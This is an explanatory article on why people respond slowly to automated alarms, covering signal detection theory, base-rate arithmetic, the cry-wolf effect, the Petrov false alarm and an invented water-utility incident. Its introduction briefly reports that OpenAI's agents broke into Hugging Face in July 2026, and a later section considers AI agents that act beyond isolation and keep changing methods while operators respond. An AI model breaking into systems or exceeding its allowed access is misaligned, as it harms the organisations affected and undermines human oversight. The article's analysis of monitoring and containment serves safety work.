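# Delayed human responses to automated alarms, and emergencies mistaken for ordinary faults

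## What has to happen between an alarm and an action?

An automated alarm is a signal, usually a sound, a light or a message, that calls a person's attention to a possible danger. Refineries, hospitals, aircraft, water utilities and computer networks all rely on alarms, which network specialists call "alerts". The Energy Institute's *Human factors briefing note no. 2* (2011) describes an alarm as indicating a problem "requiring the operator's attention and response". Researchers study how long people take to notice and respond to alarms, what takes up that time, and why trained staff sometimes treat a real emergency as an ordinary fault. Most of the older work comes from the control rooms of factories and power stations. The subject has widened because AI systems now monitor other machines and also cause incidents themselves. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face,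 a company that hosts AI models.

An alarm system can sound when there is no danger (a false alarm) or fail to sound when there is one (a miss). A more sensitive detector produces fewer misses but more false alarms, so whoever sets the threshold is trading one error against the other. That choice affects alarm validity, the share of alarms that signal a real danger. Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025) ask organisations only to reduce both kinds of error to "acceptable levels" in *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (SP 800-61 revision 3), the current guidance on computer incidents from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

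A correct alarm protects nobody until someone acts on it. Britain's workplace-safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), therefore counts the operator as part of the alarm function in *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*. The complete function consists of a sensor, an annunciator (the device that sounds or flashes), the operator's response, and the valve or switch that the operator uses. The lower of HSE's two classes of safety alarm reduces risk by a factor of ten at most, which means that the complete function, including the operator, fails at least one in ten times the plant needs it.

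### A Saturday night at a water utility

In this invented case, a town's water utility uses a program to set pump speeds and chlorine doses. Late one Saturday, the program starts sending odd commands, and the response passes through nine stages.

| Moment | Clock | Minutes since the last | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| The anomaly begins | 22:00 | – | The program raises the chlorine dose at one pumping station, a small step every 30 seconds |
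| A system detects it | 22:20 | 20 | Monitoring software finds commands that do not fit the usual pattern |
| The alarm sounds | 22:21 | 1 | A message appears on the control-room screen |
| A person notices | 22:35 | 14 | The only operator on duty finishes with a stuck valve and reads the message |
| She judges the cause | 23:20 | 45 | She suspects a bad sensor, checks it, and concludes that the program is at fault |
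| She escalates | 23:30 | 10 | She reaches the on-call responder, the engineer whose turn it is to answer urgent alarms |
| Someone authorises action | 02:30 | 180 | Only the director may take the program offline; he is hard to reach, and then wants to hear from the software's supplier |
| Containment takes effect | 02:40 | 10 | The engineer disconnects the program and the operator runs the pumps by hand |
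| Others at risk learn of it | 03:40 | 60 | The utility warns the hospital and a neighbouring town that uses the same program |

The program runs for 280 minutes, and authorisation accounts for 180 of them. If the utility buys monitoring software that detects the anomaly in one minute instead of twenty, and the later stages take as long as before, the program stops at 02:21 instead of 02:40, a saving of 7 per cent. Suppose the utility instead keeps the old software and gives the operator stop authority, the recognised right to halt an operation without asking anyone else first. She then disconnects the program at 23:30, after 90 minutes. If she may also do this before she has established the cause, after a five-minute check that nobody ordered the change, the program is off by 22:50, after 50 minutes. Better detection then starts to be worth its price, because saving 19 minutes would cut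 the total by more than a third.

The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Water Security Initiative* (2014) gives times from a rehearsal held while the agency was evaluating a contamination warning system at Cincinnati's water utility. In October 2008, the utility and its partners simulated an attack with a biological agent at a pump station. Staff took two hours after the first water-quality alert to check operations and notify the director, which was most of the delay before the utility first tried to isolate the contamination at three hours. Field investigation began at five and a half hours, an alert from public-health surveillance followed at six and a half, and the public notice came at eight hours and forty minutes.

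In the Cincinnati exercises, the utility isolated part of its network well before field crews had looked at the site, starting with measures it could take quickly without affecting customers' service. Its plan graded suspicion as Possible, Credible or Confirmed and set actions for each grade. Staff reached "Confirmed" on signs of intrusion and illness, without necessarily waiting for a positive laboratory result. These exercises were scheduled midweek at a specially funded pilot site, so the response to a real emergency on a Saturday night would probably be slower.

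Preparing and releasing a public notice took 169 minutes on average across the Cincinnati exercises. *Delay between Sensing and Response in Water Contamination Events* (2006) divides the delay after a sensor reading into five phases. The reading travels to the authorities, the authorities verify it, they prepare a warning, the warning reaches the public, and people decide whether to comply. Only the first phase depends mainly on equipment. The paper gives the duration of each phase a probability distribution, based partly on past contamination events and other disasters. A Monte Carlo simulation then repeatedly draws a random duration for each phase to produce a distribution for the whole delay.

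That model runs the phases one after another, so their durations add up, but phases can also overlap. In EPA's computer model of Cincinnati, staff start drafting the public notice as soon as contamination is considered Possible, finish in about 120 minutes, and release it once the evidence passes a set threshold. Because staff draft the notice while evidence is still being gathered, the wait is the longer of the two tasks rather than their sum.

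### What the operator is doing in the meantime

The operator in the example made her first phone call an hour after the alarm. Stanton's *Alarm initiated activities* (1994), a standard human-factors account of what happens in that interval, distinguishes six activities: observe, accept, analyse, investigate, correct and monitor. The account draws partly on what control-desk engineers reported about their own work.

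Accepting an alarm means pressing the key that acknowledges it, which normally silences the sound. Operators sometimes press it just to stop the noise, so a log entry showing that someone accepted an alarm is weak evidence that anyone understood it. The operator then analyses the alarm and decides whether to ignore it, watch the situation, make a superficial correction or look for the cause. According to Stanton, operators who suspect that an alarm needs investigation may still try to correct and cancel it first, to see what happens. They start the slower search for a cause only if that fails. In his model, an incident is critical rather than routine if it needs such a search, and the operator has to judge this during the work, with incomplete information.

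Stanton gives the example of a pump that overheats while filling a tank. The pump may be faulty, the storage vessel empty, the pipe blocked or leaking, or the valve closed, and the alarm does not show which. The operator can work through the possibilities and find, for example, that nobody opened the valve. Or she can stop the pump, which protects it whichever of these is the cause, and send the product through another pipe. Stanton thinks this would perhaps have worked equally well. The second response puts containment (action that stops harm from spreading) before attribution (the judgement of what or who caused an event).

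Why do people see a fault and not act on it? Stanton reviews an experiment in which Moray and Rotenberg tracked the eye movements of people who were managing a simulated process. The participants looked at a fault many times before they intervened. They might have found the evidence too weak, or have failed to recognise the abnormal value as abnormal, but the explanation that fitted best was that they were busy with another fault and wanted to finish it. People prefer to handle faults one at a time, even when the later fault is the more serious. This habit is not foolish, since an interrupted operator may forget where she was, but it means that a screen full of minor trouble can hold up the response to something grave. At the Milford Haven refinery in Wales, staff faced a barrage of alarms for five hours before the explosion of July 1994, according to HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?*

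Automation makes it harder for people to intervene well, a point Stanton takes from the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge. Engineers automate what they can and leave a person to supervise and to step in when the automatic system cannot cope. But people are poor at monitoring for long periods, and someone who has not been controlling the process knows less about its current state when they have to act.

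### Who may stop the system

In Stanton's model, the operator corrects the fault herself, with no step for asking permission. This fits a fault in a pump or valve better than an emergency that involves several departments. Later frameworks partly account for other people. A research team working for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) divided the mental work of plant operators into detecting, understanding, deciding, acting and teamwork. An NRC method for analysing human error calls the teamwork category "interteam coordination".

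Computer security has more detailed terms for the part of the chain that runs between people. Triage is the first sorting of alarms by urgency and likely cause. Nelson and colleagues describe it as a quick review to verify that an incident has occurred and estimate its severity, and they advise against taking incidents in order of arrival. Escalation means passing a warning to someone with more expertise or authority. NIST uses "escalation" more narrowly, to mean adding resources or changing time frames, and uses "elevation" for bringing in a higher level of management. This distinction helps explain the delay in the Saturday night example. The call to the engineer brings expertise within ten minutes, but the engineer has no more authority to stop the program than the operator had, and the three-hour wait comes entirely from elevation.

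The guidance leaves each organisation to decide who has stop authority. Nelson and colleagues write that an incident policy usually states which roles may confiscate, disconnect or shut down equipment, and that leadership may keep the decision on high-impact steps such as shutting down critical services. Keeping those decisions with leadership can make sense, because taking a water utility's control program offline could itself harm people if the utility cannot run the pumps by hand, and a director may see consequences that a night operator does not. But HSE expects every alarm to have a defined response, and designers to set alarm levels so that operators have time to carry it out before conditions get worse. If the response includes finding a director at midnight, that time has to cover the search as well.

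The NIST guidance does not require staff to be certain of the cause before they act. Nelson and colleagues recommend declaring an incident based on the "known and assumed characteristics" of what staff see, and they count an imminent threat as an incident, as well as actual damage. They discuss one reason to delay on purpose, which is to watch an intruder and gather evidence, but they warn that this can be dangerous because the intruder may gain further access.

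### When an AI system is part of the chain

An AI agent is an AI model that uses software tools to pursue a goal set by a person. It runs a command or opens a web page, reads the result, and chooses the next step, possibly for hours, without a person approving each step. An evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves. Some evaluations instruct an agent to break into practice computers that are supposed to be isolated from the outside world. To an outside observer, such a test can look exactly like an attack, and it may become a real attack if the isolation fails.

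AI systems can enter the response chain in three situations, each requiring something different from the people on duty. In one, an AI model reads the utility's command logs and raises the alarm, and the cause turns out to be a worn controller or a human intruder. The operator must decide whether to believe a detector, a familiar problem that is perhaps harder here because she cannot check the model's stated reasons.

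Suppose instead that an ordinary threshold alarm sounds and an AI agent is behind the odd commands. The difficulty is then identifying the source and containing it. Her list of likely causes may not include an agent run by another organisation. The agent can keep acting and change its methods while she works through the list, and another company may control the means of stopping it. NIST's examples of incidents all feature an attacker, but its definition also covers a violation of security or acceptable-use policies, so she can treat the event as an incident without first establishing that anyone intended harm.

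In the remaining situation, one AI system monitors another. Detection can then keep up with the anomaly, although a monitor built on the same model as the agent might miss the same problems the agent does. The stages that depend on people still take as long as before.

The harm done during those stages depends on how fast it builds up. If the rate is steady, the total is the rate multiplied by the delay. The utility's program sends two commands a minute, so it sends 560 in 280 minutes. With the same delay, a human intruder who enters one command every ten minutes would enter 28, and a program that sends ten a second would send 168,000.

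If the fault instead copies itself between devices and the number affected doubles every 30 minutes, one affected device at 22:00 becomes about 645 by 02:40. An operator with stop authority would have acted at 23:30, when only 8 were affected. Detecting the fault 19 minutes sooner, which prevented 7 per cent of the steady harm, would now spare more than a third of the devices. Quick detection without quick authorisation, which is worth little when harm is steady, is therefore worth more when harm spreads, though stop authority still achieves far more in both cases.

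Some harm is over before anyone can respond. A program that deletes a hospital's records in three minutes finishes long before the operator in the example looks up from her valve, and an on-call rota can't prevent that. The hospital has to limit in advance what the program can reach, or let equipment contain the damage automatically. Nelson and colleagues suggest that organisations consider automatic measures such as moving a compromised machine to an isolated network. They also suggest authorising outside firms, such as internet providers, to act automatically on an organisation's behalf against certain kinds of incident.

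## When is it reasonable to wait before acting on an alarm?

How long an operator can reasonably wait before acting on an alarm depends on how likely the alarm is to be true, how much harm a needless shutdown would do, and how fast the damage grows. The operator at the water utility spent 45 minutes working out the cause of her alarm before she escalated it, and the program was raising the chlorine dose all that time. The rising dose was a reason to act sooner, but if nearly all her alarms are false, shutting the program down every time would also do harm.

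### Hits, misses and the threshold

Signal detection theory provides terms for describing how well a detector performs. Engineers devised it in the 1950s for receivers that had to pick a radio signal out of noise, and researchers soon applied it to human observers (Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock, *Fuzzy Signal Detection Theory*, 2000). The hit rate, H, is the share of dangerous occasions on which the alarm sounds; the other dangerous occasions are misses. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of safe occasions on which it sounds. F is easy to confuse with the share of alarms that are false, which can be much larger.

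Suppose the utility's monitoring software scores how odd the program's commands are at each check. Ordinary commands score 10 on average and a runaway program's commands score 14, and both sets of scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. An alarm threshold of 12 catches 97.7 per cent of runaway cases and sounds at 2.3 per cent of ordinary checks. If the utility raises the threshold to 13, F drops to 0.13 per cent, about a seventeenth of its earlier value. But H drops to 84 per cent, so the software misses about one runaway program in six.

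Moving the threshold doesn't make the software better at telling the two cases apart. Signal detection theory calls that ability sensitivity, although in everyday speech a sensitive alarm is one with a low threshold. Sensitivity depends on how far apart the two averages are compared with the scatter, and the utility can improve it only with better sensors or software.

### How likely is the alarm to be true?

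H and F describe the detector, but the operator needs to know something else: given that the alarm has sounded, how likely is it that the danger is real? That also depends on the base rate, s, which is the share of all checks at which the danger is present. The chance that the danger is present and the alarm sounds is sH. The chance that the danger is absent and the alarm sounds anyway is (1 − s)F. Alarm validity, V, is the part of that total which comes from real dangers:

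V = sH / (sH + (1 − s)F)

Suppose the danger is present at 1 check in 10,000, and the software sounds an alarm at 95 per cent of dangerous checks and 1 per cent of safe ones. In a million checks, the alarm sounds for 95 of the 100 dangers and at 9,999 of the 999,900 safe checks. Of these 10,094 alarms, 95 are true, so V is about 0.9 per cent, with about 105 false alarms for each true one. If the software checks once an hour, the operator gets a false alarm about every four days and a real danger about every fourteen months.

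Many people expect a much higher figure because they judge by the detector's accuracy and overlook how rare the danger is, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applies this idea to software that looks for break-ins on computer networks. Its example is a small site with a few dozen users, whose machines write a million log entries a day. Two intrusions a day leave traces in about ten entries each, and one security officer, who probably has other duties, handles the alarms.

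Treating each block of ten entries as one event, Axelsson calculated that a detector which catches every intrusion still needs a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be true. If it catches only 70 per cent of intrusions at that rate, about 58 per cent of its alarms are true. But if the false-alarm rate rises to 1 in 1,000, the officer receives about 100 false alarms a day, and only around 2 per cent of alarms are true even if the detector catches every intrusion. He concluded that the ability to suppress false alarms limits how well such a system can perform. He then compared this requirement with published tests. Detectors that flag anything unusual had false-alarm rates at least ten times too high, while the best of those that look for the patterns of known attacks came close to meeting the requirement.

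Axelsson assumed his base rate and called such probabilities subjective, so the percentages are illustrations. His scenario also fits quick attacks better than long ones, in which an intruder poses as a legitimate user for weeks and leaves many more traces for a detector to find. The arithmetic still holds for any rare danger. Erbacher returned to it two decades later in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) because false alarms were still numerous, and he argued that researchers should analyse them as closely as correct detections.

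Collision warnings have the same problem. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997), in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, examined devices that warn drivers of an impending crash. The National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) applies their analysis to the alerts that tell controllers two aircraft are on course to come too close. A missed conflict could kill hundreds of people, so designers set these alerts to miss as few conflicts as possible. With a hit rate of 99.9 per cent, a false-alarm rate of 5.9 per cent and a base rate of 1 in 1,000, only 1 alarm in 59 is true.

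In a 1997 review of how people use automation, Parasuraman and Riley trace many false alarms to designers who set the alarm threshold without considering the base rate of the danger. The National Research Council advises taking the base rate into account and warning users that false alarms are inevitable when the danger is rare.

### What a second alarm adds

Alarms are easier to combine using odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false. Each alarm multiplies the odds of danger by H/F, which is 95 in the worked example. The odds start at 1 to 9,999. One alarm raises them to 95 to 9,999, and a second of the same quality raises them to 9,025 to 9,999, a probability of about 47 per cent. A third would raise the probability to nearly 99 per cent.

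This holds only if the alarms are independent, meaning that a false alarm from one detector does not make a false alarm from another more likely. A chlorine meter in a water main, with its own power supply and data link, might be independent of the software that monitors the program's commands. A second monitor that reads the same command log is not independent, because a corrupted log that triggers the first monitor will probably trigger the second as well. Suppose that when the first monitor gives a false alarm, the second also sounds half the time, instead of 1 per cent of the time. The second alarm then multiplies the odds of danger by only 1.9, and the probability rises from 0.9 to 1.8 per cent.

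An operator who sees five red lights needs to know how many separate causes could have turned them on. The operator also needs to know whether quiet sensors are independent, because two on the same failed cable give no more evidence of safety than one.

### Weighing a needless stop against a late one

A validity of 0.9 per cent does not by itself justify ignoring the alarm. Let L be the loss that a stop would prevent if the danger is real, after subtracting what the stop itself costs, and let C be the cost of stopping for nothing. On average, the operator does better to stop if

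V × L > (1 − V) × C

Suppose an unnecessary switch to manual pumping costs the utility 2,000 dollars. After one alarm, the operator should stop if a useful stop would prevent more than about 210,000 dollars of harm, because the utility will pay for 105 needless stops for every useful one. After two independent alarms, the threshold falls to about 2,200 dollars. Poisoning part of a town would cost far more than 210,000 dollars, so if she had to choose between stopping at once and ignoring the alarm, she should stop at the first one, even though she would be wrong more than 99 per cent of the time.

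L includes only the harm that a stop can still prevent, so it may be small even in a grave emergency. C should include the wider effects of a needless stop, such as staff taking the next alarm less seriously.

### The price of waiting

The operator can also check before she decides. This is worthwhile only if the result could change what she does, and only while the expected benefit of checking exceeds the expected harm of the delay.

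Suppose a real fault does 1,000 dollars of harm a minute, and a search of the records will settle whether the alarm is true. If V is the probability that it is true, the search has an expected value of (1 − V) × 2,000 dollars, because it avoids a needless 2,000-dollar stop if the alarm is false. Its expected cost is V × 1,000 dollars for every minute it takes. After one alarm, the search breaks even at about 210 minutes, so a 45-minute search is well worth making. After two independent alarms, it breaks even at just over two minutes. If the search clears only half of the false alarms, both limits are halved.

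On these figures, it was reasonable for the operator to wait 45 minutes. But by then she had concluded that the program was at fault. If she was 90 per cent sure of this, then by the same calculation it was reasonable to wait about another 13 seconds. The utility then spent three hours finding its director and hearing from the supplier.

The time limit for waiting is shorter when harm grows quickly. If damage starts at 1,000 dollars a minute and the rate doubles every ten minutes, the limit after a single alarm is about 40 minutes, compared with 210 if the rate stays steady. The limit also falls when stopping costs less. If staff have rehearsed manual pumping well enough that a needless switch costs only 100 dollars, the limit with steady harm is about ten and a half minutes. If the pause is reversible, the operator can stop the program, continue the search and restart the program if she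 finds nothing, which is the argument for rules that make pausing the default.

Waiting can also be reasonable when a danger may pass without any action. In *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids*, a thesis on collision warnings in cars, Jones describes the trade-off designers face in choosing when a warning sounds. An earlier warning gives the driver more time to brake or steer, but it is more often unnecessary, because the sensor was wrong or the other car has since moved out of the way. A runaway program is perhaps less likely than a possible collision to resolve without action.

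### What Petrov's reasons were worth

In the best-known case of an officer who disbelieved an alarm, the possible response was destructive and irreversible. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding a Soviet early-warning bunker south of Moscow shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983 when his computers reported a missile launch from the United States, then four more. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) note in *False alarm, nuclear danger* that political tension was high at the time, with the United States about to deploy new missiles in Europe.

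Petrov could not launch anything himself. His job was to report attacks to his superiors, and he judged this warning to be a false alarm. Wikipedia's *Stanislav Petrov* attributes the false alarm to a rare alignment of sunlight on high clouds with the orbits of the warning satellites. According to the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov*, he had broken his instructions, and passing the warning on would have been the safe course for him personally. He told the BBC thirty years later that nobody would have criticised him for passing it on.

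He gave several reasons, which differ a good deal in strength. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* reports that his main reason was the number of missiles. He reasoned that an American first strike would have used a barrage to cripple the country, and that five missiles made no sense as an opening. The number was strong evidence against the attack he had been trained to expect, but much weaker evidence against an accidental launch or a limited strike that his instructors had not thought of.

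Petrov also distrusted the satellite system. According to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018), it entered service in late 1982 before it was fully ready, and Petrov was an engineer who spent most of his time fine-tuning its software. He therefore had an informed basis for estimating that F was high. A high F makes an alarm weaker evidence of an attack, but it doesn't make an attack less likely than it was before the alarm sounded.

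The four further reported launches added little evidence of a real attack because they came from the same satellite system under the same conditions. The message's passing 30 layers of verification also added little if those layers all worked on the same satellite data. Petrov thought the message had cleared them too quickly. That may have pointed to a fault, but it is hard to say how strongly without knowing how fast a genuine warning would have cleared them.

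Ground radar was the best evidence, because it detects missiles by a different method and sunlight on clouds would not affect it. It showed no missiles. But it could have detected real missiles only some minutes after launch, so the lack of a detection meant little at first and became stronger evidence against an attack with each minute of waiting. If radar would have detected a real attack nine times in ten by a given minute, seeing nothing by that minute cut the odds of an attack about tenfold.

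Petrov said in 2013 that he had never been sure the alarm was false. His reasons, together with the low chance of a surprise attack on any given night, made a false alarm much more likely than a real attack. They fell well short of proof, and the outcome does not make them stronger. People retell the story because he was right to doubt the alarm that night, so it is a poor guide to how often such doubts are correct.

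The cost rule supports Petrov more firmly than the evidence does. A retaliatory launch on a false warning would have started a nuclear war, while a launch on a true one would not have stopped the missiles already in flight. C was enormous and L comparatively small, so even a fairly high V would not have justified launching. The rule less clearly covers his own decision, which was only whether to report an attack. He could in principle have passed on the warning together with his doubts. It is uncertain whether his superiors would have launched on such a report, since Soviet forces may have planned to absorb a first strike before retaliating. For an operator who can pause and restart the program that triggered her alarm, C is small compared with L, so Petrov's example gives her no reason to wait.

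### Where the numbers run out

The formula requires a base rate, and for many serious dangers nobody has one. If an event has happened only twice, or never, an analyst has almost no data for estimating its rate and has to guess. The result is very sensitive to that guess, as the worked example shows when only s changes.

| Base rate | Validity of one alarm | Stop at once if the loss avoided exceeds |
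|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.7% | 11 times the cost of a needless stop |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.94% | 105 times |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.095% | 1,053 times |

This uncertainty doesn't matter if the loss from ignoring a real alarm is ten thousand times the loss from a needless stop, because stopping is then better than ignoring the alarm in every row of the table. If it is only fifty times as large, the decision depends on a number the operator does not have, and arguing about the base rate could easily take longer than the check.

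The theory also assumes that a danger is either present or absent. Parasuraman and colleagues object in *Fuzzy Signal Detection Theory* that real signals come in degrees and change with the setting. In the air traffic rules they use, a conflict occurs when two aircraft come within 5 nautical miles horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically of each other. A controller may treat a gap of 8 miles as urgent when many aircraft are climbing and descending, but not be concerned by 6 miles when aircraft are cruising level. Parasuraman and colleagues therefore grade both the danger and the response on a scale from 0 to 1. An alarm at 8 miles then counts as partly right, as does an operator's reaction to it.

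H may not hold for new kinds of danger, because it comes from tests on known ones. Axelsson discusses a large trial of intrusion detectors for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which hit rates fell sharply for attacks that were new to the detectors. False-alarm rates did not rise to match, but he suspected that this was only because the harmless background traffic had stayed the same. A utility that installs a new control program changes both the dangers and the background, so its old values of H and F may both be wrong.

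An adversary can change these values on purpose. Axelsson writes that intruders who know which patterns a detector looks for can vary their methods to avoid them, and that they can gradually train a self-learning detector to classify their activity as normal. Intruders can also exploit the people who answer the alarms. He cites security lore from 1948 that advises burglars to tackle an alarm system during the building's normal working hours, when the guards are more used to false alarms and more likely to be lax about a real one.

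## How do frequent false alarms change what people do?

The lax guards are an example of the cry-wolf effect, in which people who have heard many false alarms respond to the next one more slowly or not at all. Laboratory experiments produce the effect fairly reliably, but studies of people at work have had mixed results. Much seems to depend on whether people can check an alarm quickly and on what else they have to do.

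Later researchers usually trace the idea that false alarms weaken responses to later warnings to Breznitz's *Cry Wolf* (1984), a book about threats that are announced and then cancelled. Its chapters cover the pacing of warnings, the probability of the threat, time pressure, and attempts to restore credibility by explaining what caused a false alarm. Breznitz also thought that false alarms could do some good, according to *ATC Signaling Systems* (Ruskin, Corvin and Rice, 2020), a review for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) reports that when a hazard has a high share of false alarms, public warnings about it become less effective over time at prompting people to take precautions.

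### How often people answer a doubtful alarm

*System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* (Getty, Swets and colleagues, 1995) measured how quickly people in a laboratory reacted to warnings as the share of true warnings varied. Most responses were quick when at least 39 per cent of warnings were true, according to a summary in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014). People clearly slowed down at 25 per cent, the lowest share tested.

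In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) measured whether people responded at all to alarms that were true 25, 50 or 75 per cent of the time. About 90 per cent of participants responded at about the rate they expected alarms to be true, so someone who expected three in four to be true answered about three in four. The rest answered all of the alarms or none.

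Matching the response rate to the share of true alarms is an odd strategy when the alarms all look alike. Suppose a quarter of them are true. A person who answers a random quarter makes the right decision on 62.5 per cent of alarms, while someone who ignores them all is right on 75 per cent but misses every danger. If a miss does much more harm than a needless response, the best policy is to answer every alarm; otherwise, it may be to answer none. Answering some at random is never better than both of these policies, unless there is too little time to answer every alarm.

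Manzey and colleagues ran four experiments with a total of 256 participants. In the first, 56 students worked in a simulated chemical plant, where they did mental arithmetic to order supplies while containers passed a quality check about every ten seconds. A red light meant the system had judged a container faulty, and the student had five seconds to send it for rework. The system caught 80 per cent of faulty containers and gave a false alarm for 40 per cent of good ones. The researchers varied how many containers were faulty so that 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of alarms were correct, depending on the group. The students practised with feedback and then saw the true figures.

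By the second half of the experiment, students answered only about 16 per cent of alarms when 10 per cent were valid, and nearly all of them when 70 or 90 per cent were valid. The averages looked much like probability matching, in which people answer alarms about as often as the alarms are valid, but most individuals did not behave this way. Of the 35 students whose alarms were at most 50 per cent valid, 16 ignored more than nine alarms in ten, 16 answered some, and 3 answered nearly all. An organisation that looks only at its average response rate could therefore miss that one person on the rota answers every alarm and another almost none.

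All-or-nothing responses were much more common in this experiment than in the one by Bliss and colleagues. The wider range of alarm validities may explain part of the difference, because when 90 per cent of alarms are true, people who match their response rate to that figure answer nearly as many alarms as people who answer every one.

The students gained two points for a right decision and lost two for a wrong one, whether they had missed a faulty container or reworked a good one. Manzey and colleagues point out that with equal penalties, ignoring alarms that are usually false is sensible, though not from the point of view of safety. For the water utility's operator, ignoring a real alarm is much worse than responding to a false one, so the same behaviour would be a mistake. The experiments also recorded only what people did within the five seconds, not how quickly they did it, so they cannot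 show how long a real operator would delay.

People can also switch off an alarm that annoys them. Ruskin and colleagues count this among the causes of the Deepwater Horizon disaster. For a year before the explosion on the drilling rig, an alarm system for combustible gas had been inhibited so that false alarms would not disturb the crew at night. Records of response times would not reveal this problem, because they cover only alarms that sounded.

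### What changes when people can check

In the second experiment, 80 students could open a menu and look at an image that showed for certain whether the container was faulty. The check took about eight seconds, during which they could not work on their orders. Manzey and colleagues expected people to check mostly when about 50 per cent of the alarms were valid, because the doubt would be greatest then. They expected people to save effort by ignoring the alarms when only 10 per cent were valid.

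The students went on checking almost every alarm even when nine in ten were false. Nobody ignored more than 90 per cent of the alarms, and only two students in the two groups with the lowest alarm validity ignored more than half. The cry-wolf effect had almost disappeared, but students whose alarms were at most 50 per cent valid completed fewer supply orders, about 61 on average compared with about 75 in the first experiment.

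In a third experiment, each check took about 14 seconds, nearly twice as long as before, and people checked only slightly less often. In a fourth, participants had another task to do at the same time, which reduced checking much more. At 10 per cent validity, they now ignored most alarms, and 3 of the 12 people in that group ignored more than 90 per cent. At 30 per cent validity, people still usually checked, so the extra task only partly restored the cry-wolf effect.

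This is discouraging for the operator on her Saturday night, who was alone and already busy with a stuck valve when she faced a 45-minute check. The longest check in the experiments took 14 seconds, and the lowest alarm validity tested was 10 per cent, while fewer than 1 in 100 of her alarms would be true. At 10 per cent validity, about 5 containers in 100 must have been faulty, so participants met a real fault every two or three minutes, compared with one real danger every fourteen months at the utility. Rarely finding anything might weaken the habit of checking in a way that a short experiment cannot show.

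### Compliance and reliance

Researchers distinguish two ways people depend on an alarm system. Compliance means acting when the alarm sounds. Reliance means taking no action while it is silent, because they assume there is no danger. The water utility's operator relied on her monitoring software when she worked on the valve without checking the pump program's commands. She would have complied by acting on the message as soon as she read it.

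Joachim Meyer, who developed the distinction, proposed that false alarms mainly weaken compliance and misses mainly weaken reliance. Manzey and colleagues' results broadly fit this. In their second experiment, participants almost never checked a container that got a green light when 98 per cent of green lights were correct. When 93 per cent were correct, they checked about 40 per cent of these containers. A few misses were therefore enough to make people check the containers themselves, at least when they had time. Under the heavier workload of the fourth experiment, the same drop in accuracy led participants to check only about 9 per cent.

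The evidence conflicts on whether false alarms also reduce reliance, meaning operators' willingness to treat silence as a sign that nothing is wrong. Manzey and colleagues cite a 2007 study by Dixon, Wickens and McCarley as evidence that they do. Operators who had stopped believing the alarms would then keep checking the raw data while the system was quiet, and lose the time it was supposed to save them. Manzey and colleagues found no such effect, but they acknowledge that their method was poorly suited to finding one. They increased the share of alarms that were false by making faults rarer, which also made silence more trustworthy. The groups with the highest share of false alarms therefore had the most reason to rely on silence, and this could have hidden any loss of trust.

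Designers have to decide whether to accept more false alarms or more misses. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007) favours false alarms. A system that produced four false alarms for every miss improved both accuracy and performance on the other task, while systems prone to misses appeared to hurt performance. But the utility's software in the earlier worked example gives 9,999 false alarms for every 5 misses, or about 2,000 to one, and a result at four to one is weak support for accepting false alarms at that ratio.

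### Obeying a wrong alarm

People also make the opposite mistake and act on a false alarm. This can result from automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid without giving enough weight to other evidence. Someone may shut down a healthy process because a light is red. The same bias can lead them to overlook a failing process because its light is green.

In the experiment reported in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), participants judged a stimulus while receiving warnings, some of which carried no useful information. With experience, they partly adjusted to the quality of the warnings, but they kept responding to the uninformative ones throughout the experiment. These were particularly hard to ignore when the display combined them with the information needed for the judgement.

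The second experiment by Manzey and colleagues shows how a more reliable alarm can lead to this error. Participants whose alarms were 10 per cent valid checked nearly all of them, and so made the right decision on 98 per cent. Participants whose alarms were 90 per cent valid could check in the same way, but they often acted on the red light alone and reworked containers that were fine. As a result, they were right only 87 per cent of the time.

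The cry-wolf effect and automation bias can both arise when a person judges an alarm by its past reliability instead of checking the evidence for that particular alarm. The fourth experiment supports this reading, since an extra task made people ignore more alarms when 10 per cent were valid and directly obey more when 70 per cent were valid. A busy operator may therefore make both errors in one shift, dismissing alarms from a monitor with a bad record and obeying those from a monitor with a good one.

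Reputation did not fully explain people's behaviour. When a check was available, people tolerated a 10 per cent chance of a needless rework but made some effort to avoid a 10 per cent chance of a miss, although either error lost them two points. Manzey and colleagues suggest that people may find it easier to forgive themselves for a mistake made by following an aid than for one made by ignoring it. They also point out that the participants were playing chemical plant operators and may have felt that misses were worse.

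Whether this bias does harm depends on what obeying the alarm involves. Airlines normally require pilots to follow every instruction from the system that warns of collisions with other aircraft, valid or not, because a needless climb does little harm. The water utility's operator is in a similar position if she can switch to manual pumping for 2,000 dollars. Petrov's superiors were in a different position because acting on a false alarm could have led to a nuclear strike.

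### Nurses in a children's hospital

Hospital monitors produce many doubtful alarms for researchers to study. In *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*, Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015) filmed 36 nurses caring for 40 patients in a children's hospital for 210 hours. Half of the sessions were in intensive care and half on a general ward. Up to six cameras recorded the monitor, the patient, and every door and window someone could look through from outside the room. They measured response time from the start of the alarm until the nurse entered the room or looked into it.

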